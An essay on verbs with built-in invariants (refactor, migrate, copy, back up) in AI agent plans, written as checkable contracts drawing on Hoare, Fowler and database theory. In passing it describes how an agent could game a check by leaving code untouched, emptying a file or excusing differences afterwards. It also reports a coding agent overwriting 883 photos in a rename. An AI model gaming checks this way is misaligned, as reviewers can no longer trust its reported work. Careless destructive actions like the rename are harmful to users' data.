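# Verbs with built-in invariants: refactor, migrate and back up in AI plans

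## How a verb can carry a promise that can be checked

Some verbs for software work have an invariant built into their meaning, a property that must still hold after the action. To refactor a program is to restructure its code without changing what it does. To migrate a database is to move it to another system without losing any of it, and to back up a file is to make a copy from which someone can restore the original. Programmers have long used these verbs, which now also appear in the plans of AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. A plan step is one instruction in such a plan, often just a verb and its object.

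A plan might include the step "improve the billing module" or the step "refactor the billing module". Suppose the module charges 20% tax and rounds the tax on each line of an invoice to the nearest cent. A customer buys three items at 1.02 each. The tax on each line is 0.204, which rounds to 0.20, so the invoice shows 0.60 in tax. An agent then rewrites the module to tax the sum of the prices, and the tax becomes 0.612, which rounds to 0.61.

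If the step in the plan was "refactor", this one invoice is enough to prove that the agent got it wrong. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines the verb as restructuring software "without changing its observable behavior", and the tax on an invoice is observable behaviour. The verb ruled out any version of the module that changes an invoice, before the agent decided how to restructure it. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to know what the agent was trying to do or which way of rounding is better. If the step was "improve", nobody can tell from the plan whether the agent did it wrong, because taxing the sum might be more accurate or might break a tax rule, and someone has to find out.

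### From loops to contracts

The usual notation for statements of this kind comes from Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which uses P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. Later writers changed the brackets and letters, and the usual form is now {P} action {Q}. Here P is the precondition, which must be true before the action, and Q is the postcondition, which must be true afterwards.

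Hoare's worked example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q for as long as r is at least y. Dividing 17 by 5 takes r and q through the pairs (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). At every stage r + 5q equals 17, and this equation is the loop's invariant. It still holds after each pass because (r − y) + y(1 + q) is the same as r + yq. The loop stops when r is smaller than y, and since the equation also holds then, the answer is 3 with 2 left over.

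The invariant was already true at the first pair, before the program had divided anything. A program that stopped there would have kept the equation true but been useless. The postcondition also requires r to end up smaller than y, so the program has to do the division.

Hoare also points out that the notation covers only programs that finish. If y is 0, subtracting it never makes r smaller and the loop runs forever, but the theorem remains true because it concerns only what holds at the end. Similarly, if an agent runs out of time halfway through a plan step that moves a folder, a statement about the finished move doesn't specify what state the files should be in, so someone has to write that down separately.

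Meyer's *Applying “Design by Contract”* turned Hoare's idea into a practical method for programmers in 1992. Meyer's model is a contract with a courier. The customer must hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures at most 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs; the courier must deliver it within four hours. In Eiffel, the article's programming language, programmers can write a routine's precondition in a "require" clause and its postcondition in an "ensure" clause. A broken precondition is a bug in the code that called the routine, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine itself. Programmers can choose whether the computer monitors the clauses while the program runs.

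An Eiffel postcondition can also use the word "old" before an expression to refer to the expression's value when the routine began. Meyer uses "old" for a routine that adds a child to a tree node. Afterwards, the new child must have the current node as its parent, and the number of children must equal the old number plus one.

Those two clauses do not require the existing children to stay unchanged, though any human reader assumes that adding a child does nothing to its siblings. A routine that replaced all the existing children with blank ones would satisfy both clauses, provided the count still went up by one. Meyer's contracts can also include class invariants, conditions that constrain every routine working on a given kind of object. One such invariant is that a child's parent is the node it hangs from, but the blank children would satisfy that too.

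### What an action leaves alone

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, ran into this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. They wanted to prove, by logic alone, that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in a conversation. The proof failed because nothing in their premises guaranteed that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They could add that as a premise, but then every action would need a similar premise for every fact it does not change. With n actions and m facts, that could mean as many as mn premises, or 1,000 for 20 actions and 50 facts.

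A frame condition states what an action leaves unchanged. One of McCarthy and Hayes's suggestions was to list what each action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. That is reasonable in logic, where whoever writes the premises decides what is true. It is a much weaker safeguard when an agent has access to real files, because presuming that a file is unchanged does not stop the agent from changing it. A frame condition can guard against such changes only if a person or a program can test it.

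Put together, the pieces give a contract, a written statement of what must be true before a step, what the step must change and what it must preserve:

**{P} action {Q and f(new) = f(old)}**

The braces mark statements about the state of the program or data, as opposed to commands. "Action" is the plan step. "Old" is the program or data before the step, also called the reference version, and "new" is the program or data afterwards. P is the precondition, for example that the billing module runs and that a saved copy of it exists. Q is the change condition, which states what must be different afterwards, for example that no function in the module is longer than fifty lines. f is a mathematical function that takes the whole program or data set and returns only the part that must not change. For "refactor", f returns the program's observable behaviour, meaning everything a chosen observer can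 detect from outside, such as the outputs, errors and files written for each input. The equation f(new) = f(old) is the preservation condition.

The saved copy in P is easy to overlook, but someone needs it to compute f(old) and test the equation after the step is over. If the agent edited the only copy in place, nobody can show whether it broke its promise.

Choosing f is most of the difficulty. If f returns everything about a program, new must be identical to old and the step can't change anything. The equation always holds when f returns the same answer for every program, so the verb guarantees nothing. Useful verbs have an f between these extremes. People who disagree about what a verb means, such as whether a refactored program may run slower, usually have different f's in mind.

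Both conditions are needed because an agent could satisfy either one alone without doing the task. An agent that left the billing module untouched would pass every comparison of behaviour, since if new is the same as old, then f(new) = f(old) whatever f is. It could also meet the change condition by emptying the file, because an empty file contains no function longer than fifty lines. Requiring both conditions together rules out these shortcuts.

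Preservation conditions also chain, so if each step keeps f the same, a sequence of any length does too. This is why Fowler describes refactoring as a series of small transformations, each of which preserves behaviour and leaves the system working. But chaining works only if each step preserves f exactly. If a plan lets each step shift an invoice by up to one cent, ten steps can shift it by ten cents even though each one stays within its limit.

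### Ten verbs and their two conditions

The dictionary definitions of some of these verbs include the preservation condition. The engineers' association IEEE (1990) defines "copy" in its glossary of software terms as reading data from a source, leaving the source unchanged, and writing the same data elsewhere. A dictionary on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, has nearly the same wording and credits it to the international standards body ISO. The table below gives a preservation condition for each of ten verbs in their ordinary technical sense. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do.

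| Verb | What must change | What must stay the same | Comparison that would detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactor | The internal structure of the code | Observable behaviour | Run both versions on the same inputs and compare outputs, errors and files written |
| Rename | A name, everywhere it appears | What each use of the name refers to | Trace each use in both versions and see whether it leads to the same item |
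| Reformat | Spacing, line breaks and other layout | The program's grammatical structure | Parse both versions and compare the resulting trees |
| Port | The machine or language the program runs on | What the program can do | Run the same tests in both environments and compare results |
| Migrate | The system or format that holds the data | The full information content | Match old and new records one to one, then compare each field |
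| Move | The location; the old place no longer holds the data | The contents | Compare a checksum taken before with one taken at the new location |
| Copy | A second instance now exists | The source, and the contents of the copy | Compare both with a checksum of the source taken beforehand |
| Back up | A separate copy now exists | The original, and the means of rebuilding it | Restore the copy to an empty place and compare it with the original as it was at the time |
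| Restore | Lost or damaged data | The contents as of the backup | Compare the restored files with checksums recorded at the backup |
| Compress losslessly | The size, which goes down | Every bit, once decompressed | Decompress and compare byte for byte |

The two conditions in the last row can conflict. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 possible shorter files, so no lossless method can shrink every file. When an agent cannot shrink a file without losing data, it has to give up one condition, and the word "losslessly" means that it should leave the file at its original size.

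"Improve", "fix", "clean up" and "optimize" have no row because they have no agreed f. A fix has to change behaviour, at least on the input that went wrong, and the word does not limit what else may change. "Optimize" implies an improvement, such as faster code, but does not rule out a different answer. Fowler stresses that refactoring "isn't another word for cleaning up code".

### How strong the promise is

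Some promises in the table are firmer than others. "Copy" makes one of the firmest, because leaving the source alone is part of its definition. A process that damages the source was therefore not copying, even if its log file records a successful copy. This gives a reviewer clear grounds to reject the work, but it doesn't prevent the damage.

Other promises rest on convention, and their written definitions are looser. IEEE's entry for "conversion", which covers what programmers usually call porting, requires only "similar" functional capability in the new environment. Its entry for "move" describes a transfer that alters the source, but adds that the word is sometimes a synonym for "copy". If an agent is asked to move customer records off a laptop and follows the second sense, the records will still be on the laptop. For data migration, CEOS's *Migration*, a glossary entry from a committee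 of Earth-observation agencies, quotes a definition used by digital archives, which describes a transfer of information "while intending to preserve it", with a focus on the full information content. An archive could intend to keep everything, lose a tenth of it, and still have migrated its holdings in that sense.

The third possibility is that a tool enforces the promise. Black, which reformats Python code, parses the code before and after and checks that the two syntax trees, which represent the code's grammatical structure without its layout, are effectively equivalent. The promise then no longer depends on anyone's care or good intentions, but the check has limits. An older version of Black's documentation lists three cases in which the trees may differ. One is the whitespace in docstrings, the explanatory notes that programmers put inside Python code, so a program that prints its own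 docstrings could print slightly different text after reformatting. The check also takes time, and the "--fast" option turns it off.

The strength of a promise therefore depends on both the verb and how someone carries out the step. If an agent carries out "Reformat the billing module" by running Black with the check on, the tool checks that the promise is kept. If the agent uses "--fast", which skips the check, or retypes the file itself in the same style, the promise rests on convention until someone compares the two versions.

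## Refactor: which behaviour has to stay the same

"Refactor" began as programmers' slang. In the late 1980s Brian Foote joined Ralph Johnson's research group at the University of Illinois, which spent a lot of time reading and improving the code of Smalltalk-80, an early programming system. Foote (2011) recalls in *Refactoring's Original Sin* that they borrowed a term from number theory and described an improved piece of code as "better factored" than the old one. They rarely improved code as a separate phase of work, and usually did it to prepare for a new feature.

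The narrower meaning comes from *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (Opdyke, 1992), a thesis by one of Johnson's doctoral students. Opdyke wanted a tool that could restructure programs automatically, and nobody would use one that might break their code. The thesis therefore requires that a program give the same outputs for the same inputs before and after a refactoring.

A program can fail this test and still compile. In one of Opdyke's examples, a class (a unit of code that bundles data with functions) inherits a function F1 from a parent class and has two functions of its own, F2 and F3. F3 calls F1. If someone renames F2 to F1, the code still compiles, but F3 now calls the renamed function instead of the inherited one and will probably do something different. To prevent such errors, Opdyke attached preconditions to each kind of refactoring, such as a rule that a new name must not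 already be in use.

Opdyke also suggests imagining a circle around the parts of the program that a refactoring affects. Anything inside the circle may change, provided that no difference is visible from outside, including in side effects such as the files the program writes. The circle covers most of the code when the refactoring changes a variable that the whole program uses, but it may cover only part of a function when the refactoring changes one line.

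Even this definition excludes programs that measure the size of their own objects. Moving a variable from one class to another can change how much memory an object takes up, so such a program could then behave differently. Opdyke left these programs out on the grounds that they are rare and in bad style.

Fowler's 1999 book made the word popular and defined a refactoring as a change that makes software "easier to understand and cheaper to modify" while its observable behaviour stays the same. That purpose is a change condition, but a soft one, because programmers can disagree about which version is easier to understand. Opdyke had earlier separated improving the design from preserving behaviour, and warned that arbitrary refactorings are more likely to spoil a design than improve it, even when they all preserve behaviour.

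### Twenty small steps

*A Survey of Software Refactoring* (Mens and Tourwé, 2004) shows how small the steps can be. Its example program handles three kinds of document, each with its own code for printing and previewing. To add a spell checker, a programmer would have to edit all three. The refactoring collects the printing code in one class and the previewing code in another, so a new feature can go into a class of its own.

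This takes more than 20 separate refactorings. The programmer has to start by renaming the first print function, because the Printer class it will move into already has a function called "print". The program should still print and preview as before after every step, so a programmer who finds a fault only has to search the latest step for the cause.

Fowler (2004) thinks many people who use the word are not working this way. In *Refactoring Malapropism*, Fowler says a system should not be broken for more than a few minutes during a refactoring, so someone whose system has been broken for a couple of days is doing something else. Fowler's broader term is "restructuring", which covers any rearrangement of the parts of a whole. By this standard, nobody can refactor a document, because it has no well-defined behaviour to preserve. Fowler admits to perhaps "fighting a losing game" over how the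 word is used.

### How programmers use the word

The best evidence on usage comes from a survey at Microsoft. In *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits*, Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012) sent the survey to 1,290 engineers whose notes on their code changes had included a word beginning with "refactor" in the previous two years. The engineers worked on five products, including Windows and Office. The 328 who replied had worked in the industry for nearly ten years on average.

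When asked to define refactoring, 46% of survey respondents did not mention preserving behaviour, semantics or functionality. Most (78%) described it as a change that improves something, such as readability, maintainability or performance. One respondent defined it as "Rewriting code to make it better in some way."

The 46% who left preserving behaviour out of their definition didn't necessarily reject it, and some may have thought it too obvious to mention. In the same survey, 77% named regressions, meaning faults in things that used to work, as a risk of refactoring, which suggests that most respondents expected existing behaviour to survive. But 46% also said that they refactor while fixing bugs and adding features, so many changes labelled "refactor" probably do alter behaviour. The survey covers one company, and three quarters of the engineers who received it didn't answer.

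In 2005, an online group for extreme programming, a method that relies heavily on refactoring, was already having a "fairly heated debate" about whether refactoring changes behaviour (Keogh, 2005, *Refactoring*). An AI model that learned the verb from programmers' writing would have been exposed to both senses.

Defenders of the strict sense argue that the loose one hides work that needs discussion. Meissner, in *What happens when we misuse refactoring in conversation?*, gives four examples from real teams. One team wanted to "refactor" part of a mobile app to handle users switching off location, which was a bug fix. Another wanted to "refactor" to version 2 of an outside company's web service. The other two examples were a large speed improvement and a switch to a different style of communication between programs. All four changes were worth making, but because "refactor" implies that nothing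 will change for users, nobody asked whether the product needed the change or how big the job was. For the speed improvement, Meissner suggests "improve order read performance by 30%" instead, which is a measurable goal.

The word "refactor" can also affect how carefully people review a change. In *Distinctions With A Difference*, Beck observes that changes to structure are mostly reversible and changes to behaviour probably aren't, and advises making reversible changes quickly and double-checking the others. A reviewer who follows this advice will quickly approve a plan step that begins with "refactor", so if the step actually changes behaviour, it won't get the careful review it needs.

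Foote defends the loose sense by arguing that the strict one damaged the practice. Once refactoring had become a distinct activity that left the program working exactly as before, it sounded like a luxury, and managers could cut it when time was short. This seems a fair complaint about how teams organise their work, but it is a weak objection to strict labels in a plan, because an agent can refactor and add a feature within the same hour and still list them as two steps.

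A more serious objection is that nobody can keep the strict promise. The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring?* (2022) concedes that almost any substantial change to code risks altering observable behaviour. It proposes a weaker definition, a transformation that "preserves enough observable behavior to satisfy the project community". Johnson, who had supervised Opdyke's thesis, came to a similar view. Kim and colleagues cite his argument that refactoring preserves behaviour in some aspects but not all. The weaker definition is probably closer to what programmers do, but "enough" doesn't specify which behaviour a reviewer should compare.

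### Who would notice

Both camps need to say what "observable" covers, and Mens and Tourwé found that researchers rarely define behaviour precisely. Suppose an agent refactors the billing module of a web shop. Several things could differ afterwards, and different people would notice each one.

The outputs matter most, because customers read their invoices. But it can be unclear whether an output has stayed the same. The essay *Refactoring: strong vs weak* gives an example in which a programmer replaces two lines of code that create an empty file with one line that writes an empty piece of text. Some functions for writing text put an invisible marker at the start of every file, which takes up three bytes in the common UTF-8 format. With the marker, the file still looks empty to a person who opens it, but a program that checks whether its length is zero will get a different result.

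Exceptions are error signals that code sends to whatever called it. Perhaps the old module raised an exception for an unknown customer, and the web shop responded by creating an account. If the new module returns an invoice for zero instead, the web shop never creates the account. Existing customers wouldn't notice, and neither would a tester who tried only existing customers.

The order of side effects usually makes a difference only when something fails. If the old module saved each invoice and then emailed it, and the new one sends the email first, the results are the same as long as both steps succeed. But if the disk is full, the new module emails customers invoices that the company has no record of.

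Order also matters when parts of a program run at the same time. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* describes a program that sets x to 1, does a long calculation and then copies x into y. Another part may set x to 2 during the calculation, so y is sometimes 2. If a programmer tidies the code by setting y to 1 at the start, y is always 1. The article treats this as a valid refactoring because nobody could rely on the timing, but adds that the people who run the program might still be surprised.

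A few milliseconds more or less don't matter in most business software, but Mens and Tourwé point out that execution time is an essential part of the behaviour of real-time software. A brake controller that works out the right pressure too late has failed. Memory use and power consumption are just as essential in embedded software, which runs inside appliances and vehicles. A refactored program that needs twice the memory may run well on a laptop but fail to start on the device it was written for.

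Rewording a log message during a refactor can break other tools, even though programmers write logs for themselves. For example, someone may have set up a script that searches the billing log for the words "payment failed" and alerts an engineer. If the agent changes the message to "could not charge card", the alerts stop, and the engineer may assume that no payments are failing.

A module's public interface is the set of functions it offers to other code. thoughtbot's *Let's Not Misuse Refactoring* quotes Fowler's book on the difference between public and published interfaces. If a programmer can find and edit every piece of code that calls a function, the interface is merely public, and the programmer can rename the function and update its callers in the same step without affecting anyone outside. Once strangers' programs call the function, the interface is published and renaming it breaks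 them. XP123 adds that a rename can cause problems even in the first case, because some programs load a class by looking up its name in a configuration file and can break even after the programmer has updated all the code.

### Hyrum's law

The log script is an example of Hyrum's law, named after Hyrum Wright of Google. *Software Engineering at Google* states that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of the written contract.

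The standard example is the order of items in a hash table, a structure that stores items for fast lookup. Java's documentation warns programmers not to rely on this order, but it stayed the same for years at a time, so people came to rely on it, mostly by accident. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, a 2021 post by eaftan, explains that when a large company updates its version of Java and the order shifts, the change can affect thousands of places in its code. Some tests, for example, had passed only because another test ran first.

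JUnit, a tool for running Java tests, kept the old order and officially guaranteed it. Eaftan's colleagues instead made the order of hash tables random on every run, so that nobody could depend on a particular order again. Even that is not quite safe, because according to the Google book, some code uses the shuffled order as a crude random-number generator and would break if the order became predictable again.

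Taken literally, Hyrum's law would make it impossible to refactor any widely used program. XP123 says complete safety would require never changing a name, anything that affects speed, any code that runs in parallel, or the text of a program at all, and calls these limits "ridiculous".

Deciding who the observer is before the work starts avoids this problem. The Code Whisperer lists three things "observable" could mean: what one specific observer detects, what all possible observers together detect, or what reasonable observers detect. Only the first is much use in a contract, because counting all possible observers forbids every change and people can argue indefinitely about who is reasonable. The specific observer can be a person, a program or a set of tests. Thoughtbot recommends tests, which a computer can run, though they detect only what their author thought of. Tests can also be too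 strict. Mens and Tourwé note that some depend on the code's structure and fail after a refactoring that changed no behaviour.

The timing of the choice matters because someone who has finished the work knows which differences exist and can excuse them. An agent that has reworded the log messages could declare that logs don't count, unless the contract had already named the alert script as an observer. If the contract had left the script out, the alerts would still stop, but a reviewer could have caught the omission in the contract before the agent touched any code.

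### Three numbers that tell two versions apart

A careful-looking refactoring can go wrong even in a very small program. The function round(sum(x)) adds a list of numbers and rounds the total to the nearest whole number. Suppose an agent rewrites it as sum(round(x)), which rounds each number before adding. This is the reverse of the change in the billing module.

Both versions give 6 for the list 1, 2, 3. For the list 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, the old version adds the numbers to get 4.2 and rounds to 4, while the new one rounds each number to 1 and gives 3. The second list is a counterexample, an input for which the two versions give different results.

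More tests would not necessarily have found the error. Rounding doesn't change whole numbers, so the two versions agree on every list of whole numbers, and tests that use only such lists would all pass. The error can also grow with the length of the list. For a hundred entries of 1.4, the old version gives 140 and the new one gives 100.

The contract therefore has to specify the range of inputs as well as the observer. If the function only receives whole numbers, for example because it counts parcels, the rewrite is a correct refactoring, but it stops being correct once someone uses the function for prices.

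### When the old behaviour is a bug

If round(sum(x)) was wrong all along because a tax rule requires rounding on every line, the correct answer for 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 is 3, and the agent's version is an improvement. It is still a failed refactoring, because observable behaviour includes bugs. In an interview with Fowler, Venners (2002) assumed that refactoring doesn't fix bugs, and Fowler answered by talking about design without disputing the assumption.

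One practical reason to keep a known bug is that people may have adapted to it. If the company's accounting program already corrects the billing module's totals, fixing the module would make the accounts wrong. Feathers notes in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users can force unwanted backward compatibility on a project in this way.

Mixing the two kinds of change also makes later faults harder to trace. If a release contains both a refactoring and a bug fix and something new goes wrong, the team doesn't know which change caused it and may have to undo both, as Code with Jason's *Don't mix refactorings with behavior changes* explains.

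An agent that finds a bug during a refactoring should therefore keep it, report it and leave the correction to a separate plan step that begins with "fix". The list 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 can then serve as the test for that step. If the bug is urgent, for instance because it overcharges customers, the fix can come first, and the corrected module becomes the reference version for the refactoring. Keeping the two steps separate requires a second review, and the Microsoft survey suggests that many programmers don't bother.

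### A contract for "refactor"

For the step "refactor the billing module", a contract might look like this:

| Part of the contract | What it states |
|---|---|
| Reference version | The copy of the module saved before the first edit |
| Precondition | The reference version runs and someone has saved its test data |
| Change condition | No function is longer than fifty lines |
| Observers | The customer, the web shop that calls the module, the accounting program that reads its files, and the script that searches its log |
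| Inputs | Every order that the web shop can submit, including unknown customers and prices with cents |
| What must stay the same | Invoice amounts, exceptions, the contents of files, the order of saving and emailing, the names of functions that the web shop calls, and the log line "payment failed" |
| Permitted differences | All other log text, memory use up to 500 megabytes, and running time up to two seconds per invoice |
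| Known bugs | The agent keeps them and lists them for a separate step |

The preservation condition f(new) = f(old) then has a definite meaning. For each input x in the stated range, let view(program, x) be everything that the named observers can detect when the program runs on x, leaving out the permitted differences. The agent has kept its promise if

**view(new, x) = view(old, x) for every x in the range**

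and the new version also stays within the limits on time and memory. The contract doesn't settle how anyone could check every x, since a web shop can submit more different orders than any computer could try.

Here, "old" always means the saved copy, even if the refactoring takes twenty steps, so small slowdowns in each step cannot add up to more than the contract permits.

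## Migrate: moving data without losing any

Programmers use "migrate" to mean moving data from one store to another, such as customer records from an old database to a new one. They also use it for changing a database's structure in place, for instance by adding a column, and for rewriting code in another language or moving it to another framework (ready-made code that supplies much of a program's structure).

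Migrating code is similar to refactoring because both must preserve behaviour. But in a migration, the same line of code can start to behave differently. For example, 7 / 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. The contract can follow the one for "refactor", with named observers and a range of inputs. Researchers have built benchmarks to measure how often agents succeed at such migrations.

"Migrate" implies that no data will be lost only when it refers to moving data. When it refers to changing a database's structure, a migration is a file of commands run in order, as Madden (2026) describes it in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Madden writes for Prisma, whose software creates and runs such files. Programmers still call the file a migration if it deletes a column full of data. So "migrate the customer records to the new database" implies that every record will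 survive, while "run the migration" implies only that some commands will run. A plan that uses the second phrase also has to state what the commands may delete.

### A mapping that can be undone

Moving two things to the same place is an easy way to lose data. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a case in the forum post *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The user had asked the agent to rename about 883 photos and keep the number at the end of each name. The agent wrote its script for one command shell and ran it in another, where the part that picked out the numbers returned nothing. Every photo therefore got the same new name and overwrote the one before it, leaving a single file of about 50 KB. About 250 other files in the folder, which the user had told the agent not to touch, survived.

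A mapping is one-to-one, or injective, if different inputs always give different outputs. The agent's mapping sent 883 old names to one new name, so nobody could recover the old names from the result. *The Use of Information Capacity in Schema Integration and Translation* (Miller, Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan, 1993) applies the same idea to whole databases. A schema describes a database's structure, including its tables, columns and rules. By the paper's definition, a mapping from an old schema to a new one preserves information if it is one-to-one and covers every database that the old schema allows.

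In 1984 Hull, in *Relative Information Capacity of Simple Relational Database Schemata*, had described this as a round trip. One mapping takes the data from the old structure to the new one, a second takes it back, and the result must be identical to the original. This suits a contract well, because someone can carry out the round trip and look at the result. Old and new data are usually in different formats, so the contract needs a return mapping, here called "back", that rebuilds the old format from the new data alone. The preservation condition is then

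**back(new) = old**

Without the words "from the new data alone", a script could delete every record and then "rebuild" the database from a copy hidden inside the script.

Some moves cannot meet this condition however carefully the agent works. *On the generic information capacity of relational schemas* (Groz, Hidders and colleagues, 2026) identifies them with a counting argument, like the one that shows no lossless method can shrink every file. Take a table that records which of ten people has emailed which. There are 100 possible pairs, including people who email themselves, and each is either in the table or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables. If the new database has only three plain lists of names, the same ten people can fill them in only 2³⁰ ways, so many different tables must end up as the same three lists.

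A one-to-one mapping can still be useless. Groz and colleagues repeat an example of Hull's in which a pair of whole numbers (x, y) becomes the single number 2ˣ × 3ʸ. If customer 3 orders product 2, the new database stores 2³ × 3² = 72. No other pair gives 72, so nothing is lost, but finding all of customer 3's orders would mean factorising every number in the table. Both works therefore also require the mapping to treat data values alike, without doing arithmetic on them. In practice, a contract can rule out such encodings with a field map, which lists where each old field goes in the new database.

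This theory has had a limited effect on practice. Miller and colleagues observed that toolmakers relied on an intuitive idea of correctness, and Groz and colleagues write that Hull's systematic line of research "has lain dormant for 40 years".

### From 255 characters to 50

Suppose the web shop has a table of a million orders, with a column for delivery notes of up to 255 characters. The same column in the new database holds only 50 characters, so the agent's script cuts the 1,200 longer notes to fit.

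One customer had written "Ring the bell and leave the parcel by the red door unless it is raining", and another had written "Ring the bell and leave the parcel by the red door after 6 pm". Both notes now end after "door", at the fiftieth character, so they are identical. The new database still has a million rows, each with its own order number and a note that reads like a complete sentence.

The other shortened notes are lost too, even if no two of them match. The courier can't tell whether a 50-character note in the new database was shortened or the customer ended it there.

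*Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings* (2009) covers what someone can still get back when a mapping has no exact inverse. A return mapping counts as a "recovery" if the original data is among the possibilities it allows. For example, if a migration cuts a text field to 50 characters, a return mapping that allows any text beginning with those characters is a recovery, but it doesn't restore the missing text. A plan that describes data as "recoverable" should specify that this means exact recovery.

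The agent could have avoided the loss by checking the length of the longest note before the move. If that note had been 48 characters long, the same script would have preserved all the shop's data, though not every note the old column allowed. The contract can state as a precondition that no note is longer than 50 characters.

Checking a sample afterwards is a poor substitute. The script damaged only 0.12% of the notes, so a reviewer who compares 100 random orders has an 89% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 1,000 orders, the chance is still 30%.

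Changing the layout of tables can lose data just as quietly, though splitting a table is usually safe. *Schema Independent Relational Learning* (2015), for example, splits a table of students into three smaller ones, one of which holds the years each student has spent in the programme. The three can be joined again as long as each keeps the student's identifier.

Merging tables is riskier. *Algebraic Model Management* (2023) gives a short command that fills one table from two, taking ages and salaries from the first and names from the second wherever a row in the first refers to a row in the second. Any name that no row refers to is lost. The command also leaves out the second table's identifiers, so if two rows in the result have the name Ann Lee, nobody can tell whether the name came from one row of the second table or two. The paper adds that rules for converting one schema into another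 rarely have an exact inverse.

### What each check finds

The table below shows how five common checks would deal with the shortened delivery notes. A key is a value that identifies a row, such as an order number. A reference is a value that points to a row in another table, such as the customer number on an order.

| Check | Result for the shortened notes | What else it finds | What it misses |
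|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rows | Passes, with a million before and after | Missing or extra rows | Changes inside a row, and a lost row offset by a duplicate |
| Compare checksums | Fails | Almost any difference in the stored bytes | Differences that an earlier conversion has removed |
| Compare field by field | Fails and lists the 1,200 orders | Wrong, blank or swapped values | Fields that nobody included in the comparison |
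| Check keys and references | Passes | Duplicate keys, and orders whose customer is missing | References to the wrong customer, if that customer exists |
| Migrate back and compare | Fails for 1,200 orders | Anything that the new data no longer contains | Mistakes that the two scripts share |

A count would have revealed that 882 of the 883 photos were gone. An agent should always compare counts because it takes little work, but "row counts match" in its report is weak evidence that the data is intact.

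Checksums can differ even when no data is lost, because migrations often change formats on purpose. If the old database stores a date as 03/04/2026 and the new one stores it as 2026-04-03, the checksums differ although the date is the same. Converting both sides to a common format first solves this. But if the agent writes a conversion that allows only 50 characters for notes, it will cut longer notes on both sides, and the checksums will match even if the migration lost the rest of the text.

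The field-by-field comparison is the most useful of the five, so a plan with only one check should use this one. It finds each row in both databases by its key and compares the values according to the field map. It has to run in both directions, since looking up every old row in the new database will not reveal rows that exist only in the new one. The contract should also define which values count as equal. For example, some databases distinguish between empty text and no value, and a shop might use the difference to record whether it ever asked the customer for a note.

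After a migration, a reference can point to a record that exists but is the wrong one. For example, the new database might give every customer a new number, and the agent might update the orders from a list that is off by one row. Almost every order would still point to an existing customer, but customers who log in would see another customer's purchases.

Migrating back is Hull's round trip on real data. The return script should run without access to the old database, or it could copy the original data from there. Even then, the round trip can miss a mistake. If the agent's first script swaps the billing and delivery addresses and its return script swaps them back, the result will match the original, but parcels will go to the wrong address. The mapping is one-to-one and loses nothing, but it isn't the one in the field map. It would help to have someone else write the return script from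 the field map, without seeing the first script.

### Losses that someone intended

Many migrations are supposed to lose something. A company may want to drop a column that it no longer uses, merge duplicate customer records, or delete a person's data because the law requires it. The condition back(new) = old would count all of these as failures, so the contract has to list them as exceptions:

**back(new) = old without the listed exceptions**

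Each exception must be specific enough to test. "Drop the column fax_number" is, but "drop unused columns" leaves the agent to decide which columns are unused. When every exception is listed this specifically, the row counts must balance exactly. If the old database has 1,000,000 customers and the list contains 3,000 duplicates and 40 legal erasures, the new database must have 996,960. If it has one fewer, a customer is missing without explanation.

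Merging duplicates intentionally turns several records into one. For each record the agent removes, the list should name the record that replaces it, so that the agent can redirect the removed record's orders. If the merged records turn out to belong to two different people with the same name and address, someone will also need the removed record's contents to separate them again.

Data-protection laws such as the EU's give people a right, in some circumstances, to have their data deleted. If a migration leaves people out for this reason, the exception list should contain only their record numbers, because listing their names and addresses would preserve data that was meant to be deleted. Leaving them out of the new database also doesn't complete the erasure, since the old one still holds their data.

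The shop could decide that 50 characters are enough for a delivery note and list the 1,200 long notes as exceptions. The agent's script would then do what was promised without any change to the code. But somebody at the shop would have seen the list first and could have noticed that some of the notes matter.

Software can enforce a list like this. Madden compares an update command in Prisma 8 with the older option "--accept-data-loss", which users set to agree in advance to any data loss. If a change would destroy data, the new command lists each column or table it would delete. An agent can still approve the deletions with an option, but the approval covers only the listed operations.

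### Keeping the old data until the checks pass

A staged migration keeps the old database in place while the new one is filled and checked, because a failed check is of little use if the old data is already gone. The agent copies the existing records across while the shop writes each new order to both databases. Then the agent runs the checks, and if they pass, the shop starts reading from the new database. The old one stays, closed to changes, until a separate plan step deletes it. For a single column, the agent likewise adds the 50-character column next to the old one and drops the old one only at the end.

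Writing to two databases adds a risk, because an order can reach one and not the other. A comparison of the two databases that passed on Monday doesn't cover Tuesday's orders, so the agent has to repeat it after the last write to the old database. Testing the migration on a copy of the live database can also find problems early. In July 2026 Madden announced a forthcoming Prisma service that would make the copy and run the test.

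Staging also lets the shop reverse a migration, but going back can lose data even when going forward did not. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an old table holds each employee's number, name and salary, and a new table adds a column for age. Moving to the new table loses nothing, but once someone has entered ages, moving back discards them. Miller and colleagues conclude that a one-to-one mapping is enough if people only read stored data through another schema. If they also update it that way, every state they can create must correspond to exactly one state of the stored data.

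Researchers who study bidirectional transformations, programs that keep two versions of the same data consistent, express similar requirements as round-trip laws. One law is that reading a record and writing it back unedited must change nothing. Suppose a clerk opens an employee's record in an old form with no age field and presses "save". If this erases the age in the new table, the software has broken the law. The other law is that whatever someone writes must be there when they read it back. A form that accepts a 60-character note but displays only 50 characters breaks this law. Both laws matter while people use the old and new systems side by side, and an agent can test both with a few sample records.

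### Migrations that went wrong

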